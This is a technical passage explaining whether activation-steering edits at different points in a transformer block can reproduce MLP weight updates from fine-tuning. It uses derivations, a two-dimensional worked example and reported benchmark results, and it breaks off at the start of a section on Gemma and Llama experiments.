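# Which transformer intervention points can reproduce the effect of MLP weight updates

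## What are the intervention points, and what counts as reproducing a weight update?

Fine-tuning and activation steering are two ways of changing how a trained language model behaves. Fine-tuning continues training, which changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that stay the same for every input. Activation steering keeps the weights fixed and changes the vectors the model computes as it processes a text. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) treat both as forms of model adaptation and note that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another and seldom with fine-tuning. Steering usually trains far fewer numbers than fine-tuning, so it is useful to know when it can replace a weight update.

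In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask mathematically whether editing a vector near a transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) can have the same effect as changing the MLP's weights through fine-tuning. They compare edits made before the MLP, at its output, and after its output has rejoined the rest of the network, and favour the last on theoretical grounds. The answer depends a good deal on what "the same effect" means, and writers on the subject use the phrase in at least four senses.

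### The transformer block

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, with $d$ typically in the thousands. The vector passes through a stack of blocks, and each block adds to it. This running total is the token's residual stream.

Each block contains two sublayers. Attention gathers information from other tokens, and the MLP then processes each token separately. Each sublayer sits on a side branch, where the model copies in the residual stream, computes an output and adds it back to the original. The path that carries the original around a sublayer is a skip connection, so each block has two. At the start of each branch, a normalisation step rescales the copied vector to a standard size, so the sublayer's output depends mainly on the vector's direction.

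Let $x$ be the residual stream of one token as it enters the block. In slightly different letters from those of Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, a blog post that accompanies the research, the block computes

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}_1(x)), \qquad h = \mathrm{Norm}_2(x'), \qquad y = \mathrm{MLP}(h), \qquad z = x' + y.$$

The notation omits attention's dependence on the vectors of other tokens. The vector $x'$ is the residual stream after attention, $h$ is the MLP's input, $y$ is its output, and $z$ is the block's output, which enters the next block.

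Most current models, among them Llama, Gemma and Qwen, use a gated MLP, or GLU:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h.$$

The gate projection $W_g$ and the up projection $W_u$ each turn the $d$ numbers of $h$ into a longer list. The function $\phi$ acts on each number of the first list separately and is nonlinear, which lets the MLP do more than a single matrix could. The operation $\odot$ then multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The result is the hidden vector $m$, which the down projection $W_d$ maps back to $d$ numbers. Older transformers have a simpler MLP with two matrices, $W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}h)$, often with $\phi = \mathrm{ReLU}$, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

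Not every model fits these equations exactly. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes a Gemma block as applying a further normalisation to the result of $W_d$ before the sum. "The MLP's output" could then mean the vector before or after that normalisation.

### Weight updates

Full fine-tuning trains every weight in the model, including those of attention and normalisation. It replaces each matrix $W$ with $W + \delta W$, and the model's owner has to store a complete new set of weights for each task.

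LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps $W$ frozen and trains only an update $\delta W = BA$. If $W$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, then $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, often 8 or 16. A 2,048 by 8,192 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 update to it has about 82,000 trainable parameters. The update is less flexible than a full one because, for every input, the change in the layer's output is a combination of the same $r$ directions, the columns of $B$.

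In both cases $\delta W$ is a constant but its effect is not. On an input $h$ the output of the layer changes by $\delta W h$, which is large for some inputs and zero for others. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this to put weight updates and steering into one formula. A linear layer computes $Wh + b$, where the bias $b$ is a constant vector, and an intervention on the layer changes its output by

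$$\Delta h = m_1\,\delta W\,h + m_2\,\delta b,$$

with $m_1$ and $m_2$ setting the strengths. LoRA is the case $\delta b = 0$ with a low-rank $\delta W$. Adding a fixed steering vector is the case $\delta W = 0$. So a fixed vector at the output of a linear layer already is a kind of weight update, namely a change of bias, although many current models have no biases in their MLPs for fine-tuning to change.

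This formula is enough for a single linear layer but not for an MLP, because an update to $W_g$ or $W_u$ reaches the output only through the nonlinear step between the MLP's matrices.

### Activation edits and the four kinds of adapter

An activation edit replaces a vector $h$ in the forward pass with $h + \delta h$. The adapter is the function that computes $\delta h$, usually from the vector being edited. Adila and Cooper distinguish four kinds of adapter. In the formulas that follow, $h$ is the adapter's input, even when that is not the vector being edited.

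The simplest is a fixed vector, the same for every token and every text:

$$\delta h = v.$$

A low-rank linear adapter lets the edit vary with the input. A matrix $D$ with $r$ rows squeezes $h$ down to $r$ numbers and a matrix $U$ with $r$ columns expands them again:

$$\delta h = U D h + b.$$

*ReFT* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind. Its main version, LoReFT, computes $\delta h = R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$, where the $r$ rows of $R$ are orthonormal. The term $-Rh$ removes what $h$ already contains along those $r$ directions, and $Wh + b$ supplies a learned replacement, so everything outside those directions is unchanged. A looser version, DiReFT, drops the subtraction and the constraint on $R$, which gives it the general form above except for where the bias enters. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), such adapters have roughly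 $2rd$ trained parameters at each intervention point, compared with roughly $d$ for a single steering vector.

A nonlinear bottleneck adapter puts a bend between the two matrices:

$$\delta h = U\,\phi(D h).$$

This is a very small MLP with $r$ hidden units. Its output still lies in the span of the $r$ columns of $U$, but the coefficient on each column can now be a nonlinear function of $h$.

The oracle has no formula with trained parameters. It is the difference between the hidden state of the fine-tuned model and that of the base model at the same place:

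$$\delta h_{\text{oracle}} = h_{\text{FT}} - h_{\text{base}}.$$

Adding the oracle to the base model's vector replaces that vector with the fine-tuned one. Computing the oracle requires the fine-tuned model, so it has no practical use as a method. Adila and colleagues use it as a target for trainable adapters. If an adapter comes close to the oracle at every block, the edited model will behave much like the fine-tuned one.

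### Where the edit goes in, and what the adapter reads

The candidate places are easiest to see on the block equation $z = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}_2(x'))$.

| Edit | Block output after the edit | What the adapter reads |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-MLP, branch-only | $x' + \mathrm{MLP}(h + \delta h)$ | the MLP's input $h$ |
| Pre-MLP, attention-output | $(x' + \delta h) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}_2(x' + \delta h))$ | the output of attention |
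| Post-MLP | $x' + (y + \delta h)$ | the MLP's output $y$ |
| Post-block | $(x' + y) + \delta h$ | the sum $z = x' + y$ |

The table has two pre-MLP rows because the literature uses one name for two operations. In their paper, Adila and colleagues define pre-MLP steering as an update to the MLP's input, and in their derivation the update reaches only the MLP. In the blog post, Adila and Cooper define it as an edit to the output of attention, before the skip connection and the normalisation. This edit enters $x'$, then reaches $z$ both through the MLP and through the skip connection around it. If the MLP's output didn't respond to the edit, the block's output would still move by $\delta h$, whereas an edit to the MLP's input alone would have no effect.

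In the last two rows, by contrast, two names describe the same arithmetic operation. Addition is associative, so a given vector has the same effect on $z$ whether it is added before or after the skip connection. A fixed vector is therefore the same edit at both points. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the two edits can be identical if nothing restricts how $\delta h$ depends on the input. When an adapter computes the vector, the edits can differ because the adapter's input depends on where it is placed. A post-MLP adapter receives only $y$, while a post-block adapter receives the sum $x' + y$ but not the two terms separately.

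*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) distinguished between reading and writing before this debate began. It describes each adaptation method by several independent choices, including which vector the method modifies and whether the added module is sequential or parallel. A sequential module takes as input the same vector that it modifies, while a parallel module takes the input of the sublayer whose output it modifies. All the adapters in the table are sequential except the fixed vector, which has no input. LoRA is parallel because it takes the same input as its weight matrix and adds to that matrix's output. An update to $W_d$ therefore takes as input the hidden vector $m$, which is longer than $h$, $y$ or $z$ and is not available to any adapter in the table.

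Published descriptions also disagree about where ReFT intervenes. Adila and Cooper classify it as post-MLP steering and write its formula with the MLP's output $y$ as the input. Wu and colleagues define it as acting on the hidden representation that a whole layer has just produced, and they observe in a footnote that LoRA cannot apply there because the residual stream has no weights. By this definition, ReFT is a low-rank linear edit at the post-block point, usually at selected token positions. If another post-block adapter then outscores ReFT, that does not by itself show that one location is better than another.

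### A two-dimensional example

The differences are easier to see in a very small block with a two-dimensional residual stream and no attention or normalisation. Its MLP is the plain kind, with $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ both equal to the identity matrix, so $\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the block returns $h + \mathrm{ReLU}(h)$.

Two weight updates will serve as targets. Update A adds 0.1 to the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ at row 2, column 1. Update B adds 0.1 to the input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ at the same place. Each lets a tenth of the first coordinate leak into the second, A after the ReLU and B before it:

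$$\mathrm{MLP}_A(h) = \begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)\\ \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2) + 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{MLP}_B(h) = \begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)\\ \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 + 0.1\,h_1)\end{pmatrix}.$$

| | $h = (1, -1)$ | $h = (1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output before any update | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| Block output before any update | $(2, -1)$ | $(2, 2)$ |
| Change from Update A | $(0, 0.1)$ | $(0, 0.1)$ |
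| Change from Update B | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0.1)$ |

At $(1, -1)$, Update B raises the second coordinate of the ReLU's input from $-1$ to $-0.9$. The ReLU maps both values to zero, so the output doesn't change. At $(1, 1)$, the ReLU passes the extra 0.1, and the two updates have the same effect. The skip connection adds $h$ unchanged to the MLP's output, so the changes in the table are the same for the MLP's output and the block's.

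### Four standards of reproduction

In the most lenient sense, an edit reproduces an update if, for a single token's vector, it gives the same output as the updated weights. In the example, adding $(0, 0.1)$ to the MLP's output at $h = (1, 1)$ reproduces Update A in this sense. The same edit also reproduces Update B, so a match at one token establishes little.

The same looseness appears when translating in the other direction, from activations to weights. In *Learning without training*, a study of how prompts affect a model, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) ask which weight updates change a layer's output by a required amount $\delta$ on one given input $v$. The rank-one solutions are $\delta w^\top / \langle w, v\rangle$, for any $w$ not perpendicular to $v$. For the output matrix of the example at $h = (1, 1)$, with $\delta = (0, 0.1)$, choosing $w = (1, 0)$ gives Update A. Choosing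 $w = (0, 1)$ moves the 0.1 to row 2, column 2, and $w = (1, 1)$, which gives the smallest update, puts 0.05 in each place. The three updates have the same effect on the MLP input $(1, 1)$, but on $(1, -1)$ they raise the second output coordinate by 0.1, 0 and 0.05 respectively.

Goldwaser and colleagues extend this kind of result to modern gated blocks. Let $h_C$ be the MLP's input with a prompt present and $h$ the input without it. Changing $W_g$ by $W_g(h_C - h)h^\top/\lVert h\rVert^2$ makes the new matrix give the same output on $h$ as the old one gave on $h_C$. A similar patch to $W_u$, plus a change in the scale of the output normalisation to account for the skip connection, reproduces the whole block's output. In Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, the patched model without the prompt gave almost the same next-token probabilities as the original with it, but the patches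 had to be recomputed for every token. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, also find that different positions in a text need different weight updates. An exact equivalence can therefore hold at each token even if no single update works for two tokens in a row.

Fine-tuning produces one $\delta W$ and applies it to every input, so the fair counterpart is one adapter, with its parameters fixed after training, that gives the right output for every input. The one-token standard is weaker because it allows a different edit for each token. For Update B, adding a fixed vector $(0, 0.1)$ at the MLP's output meets the one-token standard at $(1, 1)$ but fails at $(1, -1)$, where the correct change is zero. Similarly, Adila and Cooper remark that, for edits before the MLP, a condition that must hold for every token at once is very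 restrictive.

A first-order match relaxes exactness instead. Suppose a number $s$ scales the weight update, with $s = 0$ for the base model. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, expand a hidden state $g$ of the updated model in powers of $s$. For a single update their expansion and its error bound read

$$g(x, s) = g(x, 0) + s\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial s}(x, 0) + r(s), \qquad \lVert r(s)\rVert \le \frac{s^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\,\sup_{0 \le s^* \le s}\left|\frac{\partial^2 g_i}{\partial s^2}(x, s^*)\right|.$$

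The middle term is an activation edit, and $r(s)$ is the error it leaves. The bound depends on the square of $s$, so for small updates, halving the update cuts the permitted error to about a quarter. An edit is a first-order match if its remaining error shrinks in this way. The definition doesn't guarantee a small error at the size of update that training produces. That error depends on the network's second derivatives, which measure how quickly its slope changes.

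The middle term also depends on $x$, so the expansion gives a separate edit for each input. To obtain an ordinary steering vector, Kunda and colleagues average the derivative over a dataset. In the example, the derivative for Update B (with $s$ as the size of the added entry) is $(0, 0)$ at $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$ at $(1, 1)$, so the average is $(0, 0.5)$. At $s = 0.1$, the averaged vector adds $(0, 0.05)$, which is too much for the first input and too little for the second. Halving the update only halves this error, so the averaged vector does not match the update to first order, even though the individual edits do. A claim of first-order equivalence therefore has to specify whether it allows a new edit for each input.

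The remaining standard is to compare results on a task, without comparing the vectors. Adila and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, scored 60.3% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge after full fine-tuning and 60.3% on average with a trained post-block adapter. Equal scores may be all that matters to someone who wants a substitute for fine-tuning that takes less compute, but they are weak evidence that the adapter reproduces the weight update. In principle, two models with that score could differ on 79% of the questions, with only one of them right each time, and even where both are right they may have computed the answer differently.

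An exact match for every input is the strongest of the four. It implies an exact match at any one token, and it implies a first-order match because an error of zero is within any bound. If it covers everything that fine-tuning changed, it also implies the same task score. An exact match at one token implies a first-order match at that token but nothing about other tokens. A first-order match across all inputs may leave a small error at every one, and small errors can change the task score when the model is choosing between two close answers. An equal score implies none of the other three.

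Adila and colleagues use all four standards at different points. Their comparison of weight updates with edits before the MLP is first-order and takes one vector $h$ at a time. The oracle is exact and uses a separate edit for each token. In the appendix, they examine when one linear post-block adapter can copy a linear post-MLP adapter over a collection of hidden states. This is the every-input standard, although the adapter is copying another edit rather than a weight update. In their main experiments, they compare accuracy.

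## What can an edit before the MLP reproduce?

An edit before the MLP reaches the MLP's output only through the MLP's nonlinear step. Updates to $W_g$ and $W_u$ also act through this step, but an update to $W_d$ acts after it. Adila and colleagues conclude from this difference that an edit at the MLP's output can account for weight updates that an edit before the MLP cannot. They start with small changes, for which they can use calculus to split both the edit and the weight update into a few simple terms.

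### The first-order response of a gated MLP

Write the two projections of the input as $a_g = W_g h$ and $a_u = W_u h$, so that the hidden vector is $m = \phi(a_g) \odot a_u$ and the output is $y = W_d m$. For now, the edit is branch-only and goes in after the normalisation, so it replaces $h$ with $h + \delta h$ inside the MLP and changes nothing else. Both projections are linear, so the edit shifts them by exactly

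$$\delta a_g = W_g\,\delta h, \qquad \delta a_u = W_u\,\delta h.$$

The hidden vector is a product of two factors, and both factors change. By the product rule,

$$\delta m \approx \delta a_u \odot \phi(a_g) + a_u \odot \delta a_g \odot \phi'(a_g),$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of $\phi$. The approximation drops terms such as $\phi'(a_g) \odot \delta a_g \odot \delta a_u$, which shrink with the square of the edit. Multiplying $\delta m$ by $W_d$ gives the change in the MLP's output.

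A weight update leaves $h$ alone and shifts the projections by $\delta a_g = \delta W_g\,h$ and $\delta a_u = \delta W_u\,h$. The formula for $\delta m$ stays the same, but now the output matrix changes too:

$$(W_d + \delta W_d)(m + \delta m) = W_d m + \delta W_d\,m + W_d\,\delta m + \delta W_d\,\delta m.$$

The last term is a product of two small quantities, so a first-order calculation drops it. That leaves these contributions to the change in $y$:

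| Part of the MLP | Edit before the MLP | Weight update |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | $W_d[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (W_g\,\delta h)]$ | $W_d[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (\delta W_g\,h)]$ |
| Up | $W_d[\phi(a_g) \odot (W_u\,\delta h)]$ | $W_d[\phi(a_g) \odot (\delta W_u\,h)]$ |
| Down | none | $\delta W_d\,m$ |

Adila and colleagues derive the same formulas and observe that they differ only by the term $\delta W_d\,m$. The gate and up terms do have the same form, but they have the same values only if a single $\delta h$ satisfies both

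$$W_g\,\delta h = \delta W_g\,h \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_u\,\delta h = \delta W_u\,h.$$

Adila and Cooper also state this condition. If the residual stream has 2,048 numbers and the hidden vector 8,192, as in the earlier LoRA example, the condition consists of 16,384 equations in 2,048 unknowns, which have no solution for an arbitrary update. So an edit before the MLP usually can't copy even the gate and up updates number by number.

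An edit before the MLP doesn't have to copy a weight update's effect inside the MLP, because the block only uses the MLP's output. That output has 2,048 numbers, and many different changes inside the MLP lead to the same output. We therefore need to determine which updates an edit can copy inside the MLP and which it can match only at the output.

### Linear edits that are exactly weight updates

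If the edit is a linear function of the MLP's input, $\delta h = Kh$ for a fixed matrix $K$, then copying inside the MLP works perfectly for a whole family of updates. Substituting $(I + K)h$ for $h$ gives

$$W_d\big(\phi(W_g(I+K)h) \odot W_u(I+K)h\big) = W_d\big(\phi((W_g + W_gK)h) \odot (W_u + W_uK)h\big).$$

The edited MLP is therefore the same function as an MLP with the weight updates

$$\delta W_g = W_g K, \qquad \delta W_u = W_u K, \qquad \delta W_d = 0.$$

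This holds for every input and any size of $K$, so it meets the strictest of the four standards. After training, an engineer could merge such an adapter into the weights and run the model with no added overhead.

Update B from the running example belongs to this family. The example's input matrix is the identity, so $K$ equals the update, with 0.1 at row 2, column 1. The edit $\delta h = (0,\, 0.1h_1)$ turns $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$ into $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 + 0.1h_1)$, as Update B does. The two match whether or not the change affects the ReLU's output.

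Going from weights to edits is more restrictive. Given $\delta W_g$ and $\delta W_u$, the same $K$ has to produce both of them. With the sizes above, the parameter counts are:

| | Any rank | Rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear edit $K$ before the MLP | 4.2 million | 32,768 |
| Updates to $W_g$ and $W_u$ | 33.6 million | 163,840 |
| Updates to $W_g$, $W_u$ and $W_d$ | 50.3 million | 245,760 |

Linear edits thus have an eighth as many degrees of freedom as updates to $W_g$ and $W_u$. In the low-rank case $K = UD$, the two updates are $(W_gU)D$ and $(W_uU)D$. This is LoRA with the restrictions that the gate and up updates share the input projection $D$ and that their output directions come from the same $U$.

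Other adapters are harder to merge into the weights. Adding a fixed vector $v$ to $h$ has the same effect as adding a bias $W_g v$ to the gate projection and a bias $W_u v$ to the up projection, so it can't be merged into a model without biases. A nonlinear adapter can't be merged into $W_g$ and $W_u$, since each can only apply a linear map to $h$.

### Is an update to the down projection out of reach?

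Matching at the output alone allows more. Collecting everything that multiplies $\delta h$ in the first-order response gives

$$\Delta y \approx A(h)\,\delta h, \qquad A(h) = W_d\big[\mathrm{diag}(\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u)\,W_g + \mathrm{diag}(\phi(a_g))\,W_u\big].$$

The matrix $A(h)$ is the MLP's Jacobian, the table of how fast each output number changes with each input number. It has $d$ rows and $d$ columns and differs from token to token. (The blog post's version leaves out the diagonal matrices and puts an extra $\delta h$ inside the bracket.)

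Adila and Cooper argue that an edit before the MLP can match fine-tuning only if $\delta W_d\,m$ lies in the column space of $A(h)$, the set of output changes that some $\delta h$ can produce. They point out that the edit can't reproduce any part of $\delta W_d\,m$ outside the column space of $W_d$, and that the condition has to hold for every token. They conclude that a full match is "generally very hard, if not impossible".

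For a single token this is too pessimistic. In a model of the size above, $W_d$ has 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns. Its columns fail to span the output space only if its rows are linearly dependent, which would be an unusual accident in a trained matrix. So there is normally no part of $\delta W_d\,m$ outside the column space of $W_d$. The same reasoning suggests that $A(h)$ is normally invertible, as long as enough of the 8,192 hidden units respond to the input. In that case the edit

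$$\delta h = A(h)^{-1}\Big(\delta W_d\,m + W_d\big[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (\delta W_g\,h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (\delta W_u\,h)\big]\Big)$$

matches all three updates together to first order. Although $\delta W_d\,m$ has no counterpart of its own in the edit's formula, the gate and up terms can add up to it. If $A(h)$ is not invertible, the condition has to apply to the whole expression in the large brackets, because the gate and up terms of an arbitrary update can fall outside the column space as well.

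The running example shows what happens when $A(h)$ does fail. For a plain MLP, the Jacobian is $W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\phi'(W_{\text{in}}h))\,W_{\text{in}}$. At $h = (1, -1)$, it is

$$A(h) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

because the ReLU is flat at $-1$. Update A changes the output by $(0, 0.1)$, and no small branch-only edit can do that. A large edit can. Adding $(0, 1.1)$ turns the input into $(1, 0.1)$, and the ReLU outputs $(1, 0.1)$, as Update A requires. At $h = (1, 1)$, where $A(h)$ is the identity, the small edit $(0, 0.1)$ is enough.

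If Update A subtracted 0.1 instead of adding it, the target at $(1, -1)$ would be $(1, -0.1)$. No branch-only edit could reach it, because the output matrix in this example is the identity and a ReLU never outputs a negative number. A gated MLP is less restricted, because $a_u$ can take either sign, and so can the hidden vector.

Current models mostly use smooth activation functions such as SiLU, $\mathrm{SiLU}(a) = a/(1 + e^{-a})$, whose slope is almost never exactly zero. The Jacobian is then rarely singular, but the edit computed by inverting it can still be unusable. For example, a single SiLU unit with input $-5$ has an output of about $-0.033$ and a slope of about $-0.027$. To raise the output by 0.1, the first-order formula gives an edit of about $-3.8$. That edit raises the output by only about 0.03, and larger edits in the same direction do little better because SiLU approaches zero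 from below. The edit that works is about $+5.1$, in the opposite direction.

In a full MLP, the corresponding problem is a badly conditioned $A(h)$, which transmits some directions far more weakly than others. If it shrinks an edit by a factor of 100 in some direction, an output change of 0.1 in that direction requires an edit of size 10. At that size, the terms the formula leaves out may matter more than the ones it includes. Adila and colleagues describe their link between weights and activations as local and first-order, so it is not guaranteed to hold for an edit this large.

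Fine-tuning also has to find one set of weights that works on every token, and their pessimism is better justified here. The edit that matches the update is $A(h)^{-1}$ times a vector that also depends on $h$, so it changes with the token in a complicated way. The adapter receives enough information to compute this edit, because $h$ determines $a_g$, $a_u$ and $m$, but the computation is difficult for something as small as a rank-8 matrix.

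Update A shows the difference. No linear branch-only adapter reproduces it for every input. When both coordinates are positive, the second coordinate needs an edit of $0.1h_1$, but when only the first is positive, it needs $0.1h_1 - h_2$. A nonlinear adapter with two hidden units does the job:

$$\delta h = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-h_2) + 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) \end{pmatrix}.$$

The term $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_2)$ raises a negative second coordinate to zero, where the MLP's own ReLU begins to respond, and the other term adds the leak. The match is exact for all inputs, so an edit before the MLP can in principle reproduce an update to the output matrix even under the every-input standard. However, the first term stays just as large when the update becomes tiny. The construction also depends on a ReLU applied twice giving the same result as a ReLU applied once, a property with no obvious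 equivalent in a gated MLP with thousands of units.

The claim that edits before the MLP cannot account for $\delta W_d$ is therefore true when the same small linear edit must work for every token, but it doesn't hold in general when the edit can differ for each token.

### What normalisation and the skip connection change

So far the edit has gone in after the normalisation, which is where the exact correspondence with $K$ holds. Many methods edit earlier, for instance at the output of attention. Most current models normalise with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length and multiplies each coordinate by a trained scale. With trained scales $g$,

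$$\mathrm{Norm}(x') = g \odot \frac{\sqrt{d}\,x'}{\lVert x' \rVert}, \qquad J(x') = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert x' \rVert}\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\left(I - \frac{x'x'^\top}{\lVert x' \rVert^2}\right),$$

where $J(x')$ is the normalisation's own Jacobian. An edit to $x'$ then changes the MLP's output by about $A(h)J(x')\,\delta h$.

The bracket in $J(x')$ removes the part of the edit that points along $x'$, which is one direction out of 2,048, because making a vector longer has no effect once the model rescales it. The factor in front usually matters more. If $x'$ is ten times as long as $\sqrt{d}$, the MLP receives only a tenth of the edit, ignoring the trained scales. An edit therefore affects the MLP less when the residual stream is longer, and that length can differ between blocks and between models.

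Normalisation also breaks the exact correspondence. If the matrix edit $(I + K)$ acts on a copy of $x'$ before the normalisation, the MLP receives

$$\frac{\lVert x' \rVert}{\lVert (I+K)x' \rVert}\,(I + K')h, \qquad K' = \mathrm{diag}(g)\,K\,\mathrm{diag}(g)^{-1},$$

for nonzero scales $g$. The factor in front depends on the token, and no fixed change to $W_g$ and $W_u$ can reproduce it. For small $K$ the factor is close to 1, but its distance from 1 is in general proportional to the size of $K$, so the mismatch already appears at first order.

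An attention-output edit takes both routes to the block's output, through the MLP and around it, so the first-order change there is

$$\Delta z \approx \big[I + A(h)J(x')\big]\,\delta h.$$

The identity matrix in this formula comes from the skip connection. In the running example, which has no normalisation, an attention-output edit of $(0, 0.1)$ at $(1, -1)$ changes the residual stream to $(1, -0.9)$. The ReLU still outputs $(1, 0)$, so the block returns $(2, -0.9)$, the same result as Update A. This small edit failed when only the MLP received it, but it works here because the skip connection carries it to the block's output. The edit $(0, -0.1)$ likewise reproduces the version of Update A that subtracts 0.1.

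The edit can also have too large an effect, because it reaches the output by both routes. At $(1, 1)$, the ReLU passes the change on, so the same edit counts twice and gives $(2, 2.2)$, whereas Update A gives $(2, 2.1)$. The correct edit there is $(0, 0.05)$. An adapter at this point must account for how much of the edit the MLP passes on, which varies from token to token.

A linear edit to the attention output is also exactly equivalent to a weight update, but the update is to attention's weights, not the MLP's. Attention's last step multiplies its result by an output matrix $W_o$. If the model adds that product straight to the residual stream, multiplying the product by $(I + K)$ is the same as replacing $W_o$ with $(I + K)W_o$. Fine-tuning $W_o$ may be a good way to adapt a model, but the success of such an edit is weak evidence that it has reproduced an MLP update.

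### Context as an edit before the MLP

Every prompt in effect edits the attention output, because added instructions or examples can influence the current token only by changing that output. We can therefore ask which weight update would have the same effect as the prompt.

For one matrix and one token, the answer is the patch already given for $W_g$, and its derivation takes a single line. Since $h^\top h = \lVert h \rVert^2$,

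$$W(h + \delta) = Wh + W\delta\,\frac{h^\top h}{\lVert h \rVert^2} = \left(W + \frac{W\delta\,h^\top}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\right)h.$$

The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one. On an input $u$, it adds $W\delta$ multiplied by $h^\top u / \lVert h \rVert^2$, which gives $W\delta$ when $u = h$ and zero when $u$ is perpendicular to $h$.

The main theorem of *Learning without training* applies this identity to the first matrix of an MLP, with $\delta$ as the shift that the context causes. The resulting weight update has the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of all the updates that give the right result at that layer for that token. The theorem requires a match before the nonlinear step. Requiring a match only after that step would allow more solutions, but finding them all is intractable.

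The patch accounts for the context's effect on the MLP's input but not on the skip connection, which carries $x'$ straight into the block's output. *Learning without training* therefore uses a second patch, which adds $\delta$ to the bias at the end of the MLP. With both patches in every block, the model without the context gives the same output as the original model with it. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the intermediate outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

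Llama and Gemma have no such bias. For Gemma, the change of normalisation scale mentioned earlier takes its place, and in Llama-style blocks Goldwaser and colleagues use another rank-one patch, to $W_d$. The running example makes the role of this second patch easy to see. For the attention-output edit $(0, 0.1)$ at $(1, -1)$, the patch to $W_{\text{in}}$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.05 & -0.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

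It raises the ReLU's second input from $-1$ to $-0.9$, which doesn't change the output. The smallest patch to $W_{\text{out}}$ that supplies the missing $(0, 0.1)$ is Update A, which puts 0.1 at row 2, column 1. At $(1, 1)$, the same two patches add $(0, 0.1)$ to the output, but the edit adds $(0, 0.2)$, so this token would need different patches.

The exact patches are also sensitive to rounding. Goldwaser and colleagues compute the new scales for Gemma by dividing by the MLP's output, which can have entries close to zero. The patched model chose all the same tokens as the original with 32-bit numbers, but agreement fell to 87.5% with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Putting most of the correction into $W_d$ restored agreement to 100%. Falcon-7B, an open model with no normalisation after its MLP, matched in bfloat16 without this adjustment.

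A closer parallel to fine-tuning is one patch that has to work for all tokens. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for such a patch by least squares. Let $h_i$ be the MLP inputs without the instruction and $\delta_i$ the shifts that the instruction causes. The best single update to $W$ is

$$\Delta W = \Big(\sum_i W\delta_i\,h_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i h_i h_i^\top\Big)^{-1} = WK, \qquad K = \Big(\sum_i \delta_i\,h_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i h_i h_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

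Here $K$ is the linear map that best predicts the shift from the input. The patches to $W_g$ and $W_u$ use the same $K$, so this part of the patch belongs to the exact family derived above, in which the weight update is identical to a linear branch-only edit. A separate patch to $W_d$ accounts for the average shift carried by the skip connection.

How well one patch can stand in for a prompt depends on the task. Mazzawi and colleagues tested Gemma 3 1B with the instruction removed and the patch in its place:

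| Task | Original model with the instruction | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Capital cities | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up a new 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

The arithmetic patches needed only ten examples each. On the dictionary task, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7% when the questions were worded differently from the examples used to make the patch. With a single dictionary entry, rewording made no difference. Plausibly, an instruction such as "add these numbers" shifts many tokens in a similar way, so one linear map works for all of them, while looking up facts needs a different shift for each question. The paper attributes the loss on reworded questions to overfitting and suggests better regularisation, so some of the loss may come from its procedure.

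These results establish the correspondence from edits to weights. The evidence for the reverse, from fine-tuned weights to edits, is weaker. On linear regression, *Learning without training* compares the patches that represent a growing list of examples with ordinary fine-tuning of the MLP on the same examples. Both reduced the test error similarly, and their updates pointed in closely aligned directions. This is encouraging, but the model was small and trained only for this problem, and similar directions are a much weaker result than equal updates.

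### Why Gemma responds less than Llama

In 2026 Adila tested edits before the MLP in language models of ordinary design. She took a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, then added the oracle to the base model's attention output, one layer at a time and at several strengths. The task was Winogrande, in which the model decides which of two candidates fits a sentence. The model answered with the letter A or B followed by the candidate.

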